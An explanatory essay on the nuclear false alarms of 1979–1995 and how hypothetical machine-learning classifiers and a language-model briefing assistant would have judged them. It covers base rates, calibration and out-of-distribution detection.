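# Replaying the nuclear false alarms of 1979–1995 against hypothetical machine-learning warning systems

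## How missile warning works and what the replay assumes

The United States and Russia watch constantly for a nuclear missile attack, using warning systems of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that date back to the Cold War. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from one country to the other. In that time, officers have to detect it, identify it and reach the people who decide how to respond. A false alarm is a warning from one of these systems when no attack is under way. Both countries have had many, and the replay uses four of them as test cases.

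On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack put its data on the live displays of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for air and missile defence. In June 1980, a failed chip in NORAD's communications equipment sent other command posts counts of missiles that no sensor had detected. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite detected sunlight reflected off clouds, and the computer on the ground reported missile launches from the United States. On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a research rocket from Norway, and the warning system raised an alarm.

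People judged all four alarms to be false before anyone fired a weapon. The replay examines how a hypothetical program that had learned from examples to tell attacks from other events would have interpreted the same data. The answer depends largely on where the program sits in the warning chain.

### From the satellite to the command post

After the chip failure, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning chain. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes each step and is the best public guide to how a warning travelled at the time.

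Missile warning starts with a satellite. The United States launched its first Defense Support Program satellite in 1970, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Defense Support Program DSP satellites*, and the satellites' infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's exhaust against the Earth. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the sensor as a line of roughly 6,000 infrared detectors that sweeps across the image of the Earth once every ten seconds. A climbing missile should therefore appear on successive sweeps as a bright point that has moved a little further each time.

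The satellites also detect forest fires, as controllers soon found, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and sunlight reflected from clouds is a constant problem. The designers dealt with the sunlight partly by choosing wavelengths of 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, which water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Reflected sunlight has to cross the lower atmosphere twice and arrives weak, while a missile that has climbed above that air shows up clearly. Waiting for the missile to climb delays detection slightly, as the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Moscow research group, points out. The designers had therefore traded some speed for fewer false alarms before any computer processed the data. Processing on board then removes the slowly varying background, and Forden and colleagues estimate that only about half a percent of the infrared data reaches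 the ground.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites trigger the warning process by observing infrared signatures and comparing them with those of Soviet missiles from earlier launches. Missile warning therefore already relied on pattern matching in 1980. The senators write that the system has to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, yet not so sensitive that it swamps the staff with irrelevant detections, and they call this balance "a continuing problem".

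Some minutes later the missile rises into the view of a radar. This would be one of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars in Greenland, Alaska and England for an intercontinental missile, or a newer type called Pave Paws for a missile from a submarine off the Atlantic or Pacific coast. A radar tracks a solid object and can project where it will come down. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes from the satellites and about 15 minutes from the early-warning radars. An older radar system gave three to seven minutes' warning of an attack from a submarine near the coast.

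Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two types of sensor that use different physics, here satellites and radar, should both detect an attack before anyone treats it as real. The rule is useful because the sensors fail in different ways. A forest fire that fools an infrared detector gives a radar no missile to track. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive. An infrared satellite, had one existed, would have shown nothing, because the moon has no rocket exhaust.

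In practice the rule was a little looser. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) states that no significant action occurs until a second source verifies a satellite sighting, unless there is early and substantial evidence from one source alone. The article does not define "substantial". More fundamentally, dual phenomenology protects only against errors that arise in a sensor. Once the two data streams have met in one computer, a fault beyond that point can produce false data that appear to come from both.

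They met inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where NORAD had its command post and central computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the investigative office of the US Congress, counts 84 computers and over ten million software instructions in the system. The communications segment took in messages from the sensors, converted them to the right format and routed them onward. The auditors considered it the most critical element because it controlled all the traffic. Another segment processed the warning data and produced the displays. A separate device turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts.

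NORAD sent its analysis of warning data to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland in case the Pentagon was lost. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars also fed all four posts directly, so an officer at SAC had two separate displays of a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, and the other posts saw only what NORAD passed on.

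The duty officer who received the warning had more to go on than a count of missiles. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that the boards displaying the computers' output also displayed the sensor indications. An officer could therefore notice when the computer was reporting missiles but no sensor was. Reports from the radar sites also came with a human judgement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the operator at a Pave Paws site passed on his or her own confidence that the report was valid.

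### The three conferences

Duty officers did not settle a doubtful warning alone. They held a conference by telephone, and the rules provided for three levels of it.

In a missile display conference, the duty officers of the four command posts evaluated the data together. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If he saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference followed. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could lead to precautions to help the forces survive an attack. The last level, a missile attack conference, included the President. Nobody had convened one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

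Higher-level conferences were much rarer than routine ones. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences, about four a day, on events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Officers called some of them only because a sensor had changed position. Another 78 conferences, one every four or five days, dealt with detections that possibly threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Duty officers were therefore in constant practice at ruling out an attack, but outside exercises they had never had to conclude that one was under way.

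Only four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980. The first, on 3 October 1979, came after a coastal radar mistook an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. The call reached Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the President's national security adviser, at four in the morning. He said afterwards that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The simulated attack of 9 November led to the second. The third came on 15 March 1980, when Soviet forces launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The "fan" of one track, the range of places where the missile might come down, took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on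 Missile Warning*. The failed chip caused the fourth, on 3 June. Two of the four therefore began with real objects in the sky and two inside NORAD's own equipment, and this difference matters a good deal for any machine that works on sensor data.

Sources disagree on the total. GAO lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, when the chip failed again. But a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm stayed below that level, and the Secretary of Defense also mentions only a missile display conference, so four seems the better figure.

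Such calls were not new in 1979. In June 1978, Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) reported the third of that year, which lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error in a North Dakota radar's system. Odom added that an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar came near the end of the warning sequence. If only the last sensor detects a missile, all the earlier ones must have missed it. A machine could in principle learn to make this inference from the order of the reports, without examining the signal itself, but only if it received reports from every sensor.

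### The Soviet chain

In the Soviet Union, according to the reconstruction in Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), one division of the early-warning army ran the satellites from a centre south of Moscow, and other divisions ran the radars. Reports went from the satellite centre to the army's command post, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff, which had the authority to act. The system graded its alarms from "a single target" to "a massive launch", and some apparently went up the whole chain automatically, before the officers' assessment. Satellite and radar reports presumably came together only at the army's command post, one level above the officers who first saw a satellite alarm. Even an alarm that everyone believed would have led first to a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible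 to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

### What a classifier is

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign inputs to categories, each with a score. Nobody gives it a written description of a missile. Suppose its makers collect recordings of ten thousand heat events and label six hundred of them "missile" and the rest "fire", "sunlight" or "other". These labelled recordings are the training data. The program guesses a label for each recording, and a training procedure compares the guess with the correct label and adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After many rounds, the guesses mostly match the labels. The makers hope the program will also be right about events outside the collection, and they usually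 hold back some recordings to test this.

For each new event, the program gives every category a score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.93 for "missile" means that the event closely resembles the training examples with that label, in the features the program has learned to use. Whether there is also a 93% chance of a missile depends on several things, including how rare missiles are.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the alarm goes off. At a threshold of 0.5, the machine will detect nearly every launch but will also raise alarms for a fair number of forest fires. At 0.99, it will ignore most of the fires but may miss a faint or unusual launch. The same tradeoff between false alarms and missed launches troubled Hart and Goldwater. Machine learning can improve the tradeoff if the program finds features that separate fires from missiles better than the old comparison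 did, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

The senators do not describe how the signature comparison of 1980 worked, so it is hard to say how much a classifier would have differed from it. Presumably engineers decided which features of a signature to store and how close a match had to be. A classifier learns its own features, which may well be better but are usually harder to inspect.

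### Three machines at three places

The replay places a hypothetical machine-learning system at each of three points in the chain. Each system gives the people on duty an assessment but cannot order any action.

The sensor classifier uses only the raw signal from one satellite or one radar to determine whether a missile is present. The satellite signal is a series of brightness readings, and the radar signal is a track of positions and speeds. A US version on the ground would have had only the small fraction of data that the satellites sent down. A Soviet version would have had more because, according to Forden and colleagues, Soviet and Russian satellites transmit essentially all their raw data to the ground. Ground processing is still used for missile warning. Space Operations Command, a branch of the US Space Force, says one of its squadrons accepted a new version for missile-warning satellites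 in September 2025.

The fusion classifier combines the reports from all sensors into one judgement of attack or no attack. It would naturally run on NORAD's central computer or, on the Soviet side, at the command post of the early-warning army. It could learn patterns that no single sensor reveals, including the one behind Odom's remark about the radar in North Dakota. It depends entirely on the reports being what they appear to be.

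The briefing assistant is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It reads the displays and messages at a command post and advises the duty officer. It sees the widest range of information of the three machines. At SAC it could compare NORAD's display with the one that came directly from the sensors, and at any post it could consider a notice about a planned rocket launch if somebody had forwarded it. It has no access to raw signals, so a false number on a screen looks the same to it as a correct one.

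Each machine is replayed under two assumptions about training. A period-trained machine has learned only from data recorded before the event, while a simulation-trained machine has also learned from simulated attacks. The simulations are included because nobody has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so the records contain none. A period-trained sensor classifier can learn from test launches instead, because an armed missile's exhaust looks like that of any other missile of its type. A period-trained fusion classifier has a bigger problem, because its "attack" category contains no examples. It can learn what ordinary days look like and give a high score to departures from them, but a departure may not be an attack. Simulated attacks supply the missing examples, but the machine then learns to recognise an attack as the simulation's designers imagined it. The period-trained briefing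 assistant learns from manuals, logs and messages up to the date in question, and the simulation-trained version also learns from the scripts of exercises.

The replay then gives each machine one of four verdicts on each alarm:

- Reject: it calls the alarm false.
- Miss: it gives no useful judgement, because the error lies outside what it receives.
- Confirm: it calls the alarm a real attack.
- Abstain: it says that it cannot tell, for instance because the score falls in a middle band that its designers have set aside for doubtful cases.

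The verdicts "reject" and "miss" are easy to confuse. If the sensors detect nothing but a fault further down the chain fills the screens with missiles, a sensor classifier will correctly report nothing. The verdict is still a miss, because the alarm never passed through the classifier and so was never judged by it. An officer might well draw a conclusion from the classifier's report, but that would be the officer's judgment rather than the classifier's.

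### Rules for a fair replay

It is easy to rig an exercise like this without intending to, and three rules are meant to prevent it.

The replay introduces a machine-learning system and keeps everything else as it was. The sensors have the same blind spots, messages travel by the same routes, and the same people follow the same procedures. Computers of the time could not have run some of these systems, but we assume they could so that the replay can include them.

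The machine's training data may include nothing from after the event. This rule is hardest to meet for the briefing assistant, because any current language model has almost certainly been trained on accounts of all four alarms. Asking one what it would have advised in September 1983 therefore tests its memory of the history as much as its judgement. A fair test would need an assistant trained only on text from before the day of the alarm.

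Finally, the replay assumes that the designers did not know which error was coming. This assumption is easiest to break when choosing the training data. For example, someone building a classifier today for the Soviet satellite that raised the 1983 alarm will naturally include a few thousand images of sunlit cloud at an awkward angle, labelled "not a missile". The classifier will then reject the alarm because its designer already knew what had caused it, so the result does not show that machine learning would have prevented the incident.

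Leaving out sunlit cloud altogether would be unfair in the other direction. Soviet engineers knew about reflected sunlight, and Forden and colleagues explain that the satellites' orbits gave them a grazing view of the US missile fields, so most of a missile's powered flight appeared against black space rather than a bright background. The fair training set contains sunlit cloud in the amounts and at the angles that the satellites had recorded by September 1983. Podvig notes that the Soviet military had formally accepted the system only in December 1982. One way to check for hindsight is to ask whether a designer who expected a quite different failure would have picked the same examples.

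### What the public record lacks

No outsider can assemble that training set. The raw sensor data from the four alarms are not public, and neither are the stored signatures that the American system used for its comparisons.

The Soviet side is less well documented than the American. Podvig calls its record "fragmentary and incomplete", with hardly any documents about accidents. Most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Forden and colleagues note that Russia has never released official details of the 1995 incident. NASA's radar track shows where the rocket flew, but the return the Russian radar received is still unknown.

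The American record is fuller but also has gaps. NORAD did not count false messages from its computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen could give Hart and Goldwater only an impression that they might occur two or three times a year. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure" in the 1979 alarm "could not be replicated", according to the National Security Archive. The number of missiles on the screens that night also varies by source. Robert Gates, a White House staff member at the time and later Secretary of Defense, gives 2,200 in his memoirs, while a later release from the National Security Archive gives 1,400.

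Every verdict in the replay is therefore an inference, some firmer than others. If an error arose downstream of the classifier, the layout of the warning chain is enough to show that the classifier could not have judged it, and the US layout is well documented. The score a classifier would have given a signal that did reach it is far less certain, because estimating it relies on the physics of the signal and a guess about what the training data would have contained.

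## What a classifier's confidence means on rare and unfamiliar inputs

How much a duty officer should believe a score of 0.93 for "missile" depends on how often attacks occur and on whether the signal resembles anything in the training data. The rate of attacks is hard to estimate because there has never been one, and the signal may be unlike the training data because a false alarm often starts with something nobody has recorded before.

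### Rare attacks and false confirmations

The base rate of an event is how often it occurs at all, before anyone has looked at the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest here when written in odds:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. If a machine confirms every real attack and wrongly confirms 0.1% of other events, its "confirm" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which would be overwhelming evidence for most purposes.

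Even if a classifier's confirmation multiplies the odds of a nuclear attack by 1,000, an attack can remain very unlikely. Duty officers held 1,622 conferences in 1979, on routine events and possible threats together. This illustration treats those as the events a fusion classifier would have had to judge in a year. It also assumes an average of one attack per 1,000 years, an invented figure because nobody knows the true rate. The odds that any one event is an attack are then 1 to about 1.6 million, and a confirmation raises them only to 1 to 1,622. The classifier would falsely confirm an attack about 1.6 times a year, and about 0.06% of its confirmations would be correct.

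For a confirmed attack to be as likely real as false, the false-confirmation rate would have to fall to about 6 in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, testers need about 3/p independent events without an error. If the true rate were p, the chance of n such events in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. Here that means 4.9 million error-free events, which would take 3,000 years to accumulate at the 1979 rate.

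Most of the 1,622 events were trivial, but limiting the test to the 78 possible threats would not shorten it. The machine could then tolerate a higher error rate, about 13 in a million, and testers would need only 234,000 events, but at 78 events a year this would still take 3,000 years. The number of events per year cancels out, so the test always takes about three times the average interval between attacks. Testing on simulated events would be faster, but it would measure errors only on the events that somebody thought to simulate. The real record also contains fewer independent tests than a simple count suggests, because several alarms with one cause amount to a single test.

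In theory, dual phenomenology offers a way around this. Suppose the satellites and the radars each had their own machine, each machine wrongly confirmed 0.1% of events, and the errors were independent. Both would then be wrong together about once in a million events, and a joint confirmation would be real about 38% of the time. Testers could establish each error rate separately with about 3,000 events, less than two years' worth. But the 38% figure depends on the errors being independent. If just 1% of one machine's errors had a cause that also fooled the other, a joint confirmation would be real only about 5% of the time. A fault in a computer that receives both data streams could be such a cause.

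*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), a satellite design study, assumes a false-alarm probability of one in a million for infrared detection. This is the chance that random noise crosses the threshold in a single test of the signal. The study calculates that an intercontinental missile's exhaust would stand about 780,000 times above the sensor's noise, even from geostationary orbit some 36,000 kilometres up. Detection is therefore practically certain, which supports the assumption that the machine misses almost nothing. But even at that low false-alarm rate, noise alone would cross the threshold some fifty times a day on a Defense Support Program satellite, whose roughly 6,000 detectors sweep the Earth every ten seconds and take at least 52 million readings a day. The one-in-a-million figure also does not cover sunlight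 or forest fires, because they are real sources of infrared radiation.

### When a crisis raises the base rate

A fair objection to the example is that nobody would apply a thousand-year average in the middle of a crisis. If two countries are close to war, the prior odds of an attack are much higher, so the same verdict from the same machine is more credible. The table repeats the calculation for two invented crises, keeping the false-confirmation rate at 0.1% and the number of events per week as in 1979.

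| | Ordinary year | Tense month | Week close to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of an attack in the period | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Events to judge | 1,622 | 135 | 31 |
| Expected false confirmations | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Share of confirmed attacks that are real | 0.06% | 7% | 76% |
| False-confirmation rate needed for even odds | 6 in 10 million | 7 in 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

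In the tense month, a confirmed attack warning is still false thirteen times out of fourteen. In the week close to war, the attack is probably real, and an officer who dismissed the warning because such alarms are nearly always false would be making a mistake. The base-rate argument therefore protects well against false alarms in quiet times but poorly in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most damage.

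The crisis figures depend on the chance of an attack and the false-confirmation rate, and both are hard to get right. Somebody has to estimate the chance of an attack from intelligence and politics, because the machine's data do not contain it. Raising that chance from one in 100 over a month to one in 10 over a week changes an alarm from probably false to probably real. Testers would have measured the false-confirmation rate mostly in peacetime, but in a crisis armed forces disperse and hold exercises, and both sides launch things they would not launch in an ordinary month. A rate of 0.1% in peacetime could easily be 1% in a crisis, and the 76% would then fall to about 24%.

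### Calibration without any attacks

The earlier example treated the machine's output as a plain yes or no. A confidence score carries more information if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a weather model. If the model is perfectly calibrated and predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of the occasions when it makes that prediction. The paper calls for calibrated models so that the people who monitor a system can tell when to trust it and when to override it, which is the decision the duty officer faces.

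Testers check calibration by grouping past cases by score and counting how many in each group were what the classifier was meant to detect. This is feasible for a sensor classifier that detects missiles of any kind, because both superpowers launched many test missiles. It is impossible for a fusion classifier that scores events for "attack", because none of the past cases, at any score, was an attack. A classifier would match that record perfectly only if it had scored every event since the 1960s at zero, which would make it useless for warning.

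Designers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but they decide how many to include. Suppose they train the classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary events, and it is well calibrated on that mixture. A score of 0.93 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13. At the example's peacetime odds, the chance of a real attack is about 1 in 120,000. The score would have to reach 0.9999994 for even odds. Probably no simulation of a nuclear attack is accurate enough to make the sixth decimal place meaningful.

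A classifier's confidence can also be unreliable even for launches that do occur. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that trained networks tend to be overconfident. Engineers have methods for correcting this on ordinary test data, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data. A correction fitted to ten years of forest fires and test launches is based on no data about sunlit clouds seen from an angle new to the satellite.

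### Three ways for an input to be misleading

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that training examples and the cases in use come from the same source, so such inputs do not arise. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that this assumption rarely holds in practice, giving the examples of self-driving cars in new driving conditions and medical classifiers in new hospitals.

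The background can change while the objects to be recognised stay the same. For example, a satellite classifier that has learned what missiles look like against the Earth and black space may receive an image in which sunlight strikes high clouds in an unusual way. The image is brighter but contains no new object. More recordings of the background would help, if anyone had collected them.

A new kind of object poses a different problem, because a radar classifier may have no category for it. A research rocket larger than any previous one from the same site produces a real track, but a classifier whose only categories are "missile", "satellite" and "aircraft" has to assign it to one of them. More data on those three categories will not help, because the classifier will still have no category for research rockets.

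Some inputs look familiar but have a false origin. When simulated attack data reach a live display, their content may match genuine attack data in every respect. Such data are in-distribution for a machine trained on simulated attacks. Because examining the content cannot reveal where the data came from, an officer or a machine needs information about the source, such as whether the sensors themselves have detected anything.

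Unfamiliar inputs, such as a changed background or a new object, often do not lower a classifier's confidence score. A system designed to abstain and hand the decision to people when the score is low may therefore not do so for these inputs.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of neural network can be highly confident about inputs very different from those it was trained on. Confidence here means the highest score the network gives to any category. The result is several years old and concerns one family of networks, but it shows clearly where this overconfidence comes from.

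A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. Because each unit is either on or off, the network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the raw score for each category changes linearly with the input.

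If an input moves steadily outwards from the origin of this space in one direction, it eventually stays in one outer region, because there are only finitely many regions. There, each category's raw score changes at a constant rate, and the category with the highest rate eventually pulls ahead of the others by a growing margin. The final step, called softmax, uses exponentials of the differences between raw scores to convert them into scores that add up to 1. With two categories, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. As the lead grows, the confidence approaches 100%, and the calculation never takes into account how far the input is from the training examples.

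The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. A satellite's detectors also have a maximum reading, but a count of missiles does not, so a fusion classifier that takes in counts is more prone to this overconfidence than a sensor classifier, unless its designers cap the counts. The theorem also does not determine which category the classifier will choose, so an input far from the training data might equally get a confident "fire".

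Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from those categories. It was still 80% on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the categories, and 83% on smoothed random noise. The network was a little less confident on the unfamiliar images, but someone who saw only the 80% figure would hardly have guessed that the picture showed a house number.

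Special training helped in part. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to spread its scores evenly over the categories for these images and for slightly altered versions chosen to make it as confident as possible. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten categories, and to 26% on house numbers. It was still 76% on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, which look much more like the training photographs. This is a problem for missile warning, where a false alarm is more likely to come from something that resembles a missile, such as a bright point that lasts for several sweeps, than from random static.

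### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

If the classifier's confidence is unreliable, designers can add a second program that measures how familiar an input is and makes the classifier abstain when familiarity falls below a threshold. Most of these detectors are based on one of three quantities.

Score-based detectors use the classifier's output to identify unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed in 2017 that these inputs tend to get a lower top score than familiar ones, and later methods increase the difference by rescaling the scores or by computing a different quantity from the raw scores. These detectors take little compute and need no extra data. However, rescaling cannot reveal an unfamiliar input when the classifier's confidence is already close to 100%, as in Hein and colleagues' result.

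Distance-based detectors compare the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of the training examples, and flag an input that is far from all of them. This works only if the representation captures whatever is unusual about the input. A network that has learned to distinguish missiles from forest fires may have kept only the features useful for doing so, and its representation of sunlight on a cloud might then be close to that of a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues describe finding representations that work for unseen anomalies as the central challenge in this field.

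A density-based detector learns how common each kind of input is and flags the rare ones. The period-trained fusion classifier is in effect such a detector. But two groups of researchers whom Hein and colleagues cite found that density models can rate inputs from outside the training data as highly typical.

All of these detectors need a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. At the 1979 rate, a machine with this setting would abstain on about 81 ordinary events a year. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, where operators stop responding because a detector goes off too often. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, 78% of the house numbers still passed as familiar with the same setting. The special training reduced this to 12%, but for the hundred other kinds of object the figure was still 71%.

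*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper by the same group, examines whether better detectors could solve the problem altogether, even in principle. In its setup, a learning procedure trains only on examples of familiar inputs, then has to classify the familiar inputs in a mixture and flag the unfamiliar ones. The paper calls the task learnable if, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, the procedure's average error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples grows.

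No procedure works for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Where the two overlap, the same input can be either, and the training examples don't show how often it is each. The task can remain impossible even when they never overlap, because infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can fit a finite set of examples. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work universally, and that different situations need different algorithms.

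Their results do not rule out detectors that work under particular conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the task becomes learnable, in a slightly weaker sense, if a gap of known minimum width separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In outline, the method accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. With enough examples, it accepts nearly all familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones.

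Much therefore depends on whether there is a gap. If simulated attack data copy real data exactly, there is none, and the theory only confirms what common sense suggests. For sunlight and unusual rockets, it is unclear whether there is a gap, and the answer depends on the sensor. The gap has to exist in the readings, and a satellite detector registers both a forest fire and a missile as a bright point. Under the rules of the replay, the designers also cannot build a detector for the particular error that occurred.

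### A test with radio signals

Most experiments on unfamiliar inputs use collections of photographs. The search for technosignatures, radio signals that would reveal technology on other planets, is a closer parallel to missile warning. There too, searchers look for something nobody has observed, in data full of interference from ordinary sources, and they train their detectors on synthetic examples. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, 2026) tests how a neural network trained for this search behaves when the signals change.

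The telescope alternates between pointing at a star and pointing away from it, three times each. A signal from the star should appear only in the three recordings of the star, while interference from Earth can appear in all six. The network, a standard design from a public competition, reads only the recordings of the star. Imran set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a signal would pass, and at that setting the network detected 55% of signals of the kind it had trained on. Imran then froze it and added 15,000 artificial signals to real telescope recordings, using ten shapes at five levels of brightness, with 300 signals for each combination. Five shapes represented genuine signals and five represented interference.

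The network missed almost all pulsed signals and broad, sweeping bursts at every brightness. It did best on an S-shaped signal, detecting 90% at the highest brightness, although Imran had predicted that two other shapes would be easier. Making a signal brighter sometimes made the network miss it. For the familiar kind of signal, a thin and nearly straight line, detection fell from 59% when the signal's brightness was half the typical noise level to 9% when it was four times that level. Imran offers two possible explanations for this but did not test them.

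The network correctly rejected four of the five kinds of interference. It classified the fifth, a thin, steeply tilted line, as a signal up to 63% of the time, about as often as it detected genuine signals. Imran attributes this to the three recordings that the network never receives. They hold the only evidence of where a signal comes from, so the network can classify a signal only by how it looks. It rejected the other four kinds of interference for having the wrong shape, without any way to tell that they came from Earth.

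Imran then tried to restore the missing evidence with a filter that compared the recordings of the star with the others and could veto a detection. The filter removed 99% of the false alarms from the tilted line at the brightness where they were most frequent, but it kept only 25 of the 1,775 genuine detections. The comparison averaged each recording over time, which smeared a drifting signal into the background. A second source of evidence therefore doesn't help if the comparison removes the difference that matters. A fusion classifier that received only summaries from its sensors could have the same problem.

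This result comes from one training run of one network, with artificial signals, in radio astronomy rather than missile warning. The failed prediction is still a reason for caution in the replay. Imran had trained the network but had not examined which shapes its training data contained, and the predicted order was partly wrong. Predictions about a hypothetical machine and an unpublished Soviet satellite signal deserve even less confidence.

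### Published missile classifiers

Engineers have published a fair number of learned classifiers for missiles and rockets, though presumably not the ones that armed forces use. *Research on infrared point target recognition method* (Ouyang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes the one closest to the hypothetical sensor classifier. It distinguishes rocket exhausts of different temperatures, each visible only as a point, in simulated images from high-orbit early-warning satellites. The published summary mentions no test on unfamiliar inputs. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes false alarms as a serious limit on how well such satellites work.

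Satellites that look for wildfires face the reverse problem, since fires are their target. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), the algorithms in regular use compare each point with its surroundings, then apply hand-written rules to remove false detections such as glinting sunlight. Engineers thus still use a special rule for sunlight, a known source of error, forty years after the 1983 alarm.

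Work on trajectories also relies heavily on simulation. Larkin, Whitehouse and colleagues presented *Machine learning–enabled missile system characterisation* at a 2023 conference, in which a neural network infers a missile's properties from its path, using 8,000 simulated trajectories. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, compared several methods on simulated launches with realistic radar noise added. Neither summary reports a trial with a kind of vehicle missing from the training data. When the same simulator supplies the training and test examples, a good result shows that the network has learned the simulator, but not how well the simulator matches real flights.

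Radar engineers study unknown targets under the name of open-set recognition. *NHPL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, proposes a method that identifies known classes of target and detects unknown ones, but the targets are on the ground. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a study of radar recognition under jamming, observes that such tests tend to use relatively clean signals. There is therefore the least evidence about unknown objects in poor signals, which is the case a radar operator would worry about.

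Dichter's 2021 conference paper *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, which had funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is unusual in using data from real launches. Dichter took second-by-second altitude and speed from the public webcasts of 122 launches by three rocket manufacturers. The program stretches or compresses a new launch's track in time to find the best match with each stored launch, then classifies it by a vote of the three closest matches. The best version named the wrong manufacturer about 12% of the time, and was wrong equally often about whether the rocket was suborbital, bound for low orbit or going higher. Its accuracy in recognising suborbital launches was 98% after a single reading and 100% after twenty seconds.

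Each launch in these tests belonged to one of the program's categories. A rocket from a fourth manufacturer would have received one of the three existing labels, because the program always finds three closest matches, however distant. Dichter acknowledges a milder version of the problem: launches on less common paths have no similar launch on record, so the program relies on distant matches and makes more mistakes. The program already computes the distances, so it would be easy to add a rule that it abstain when even the best match is too far away. Someone would still have to choose the cutoff, and for suborbital rockets there were only nine launches to base it on.

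## The 1979 test data, a false attack that looked like a real one

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The main official account is a memorandum by Defense Secretary Harold Brown, which Odom (1979, *NORAD False Alarm*) forwarded for President Carter twelve days later.

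According to Brown, the display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the data were false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's own staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches or missiles. The conference judged the threat spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

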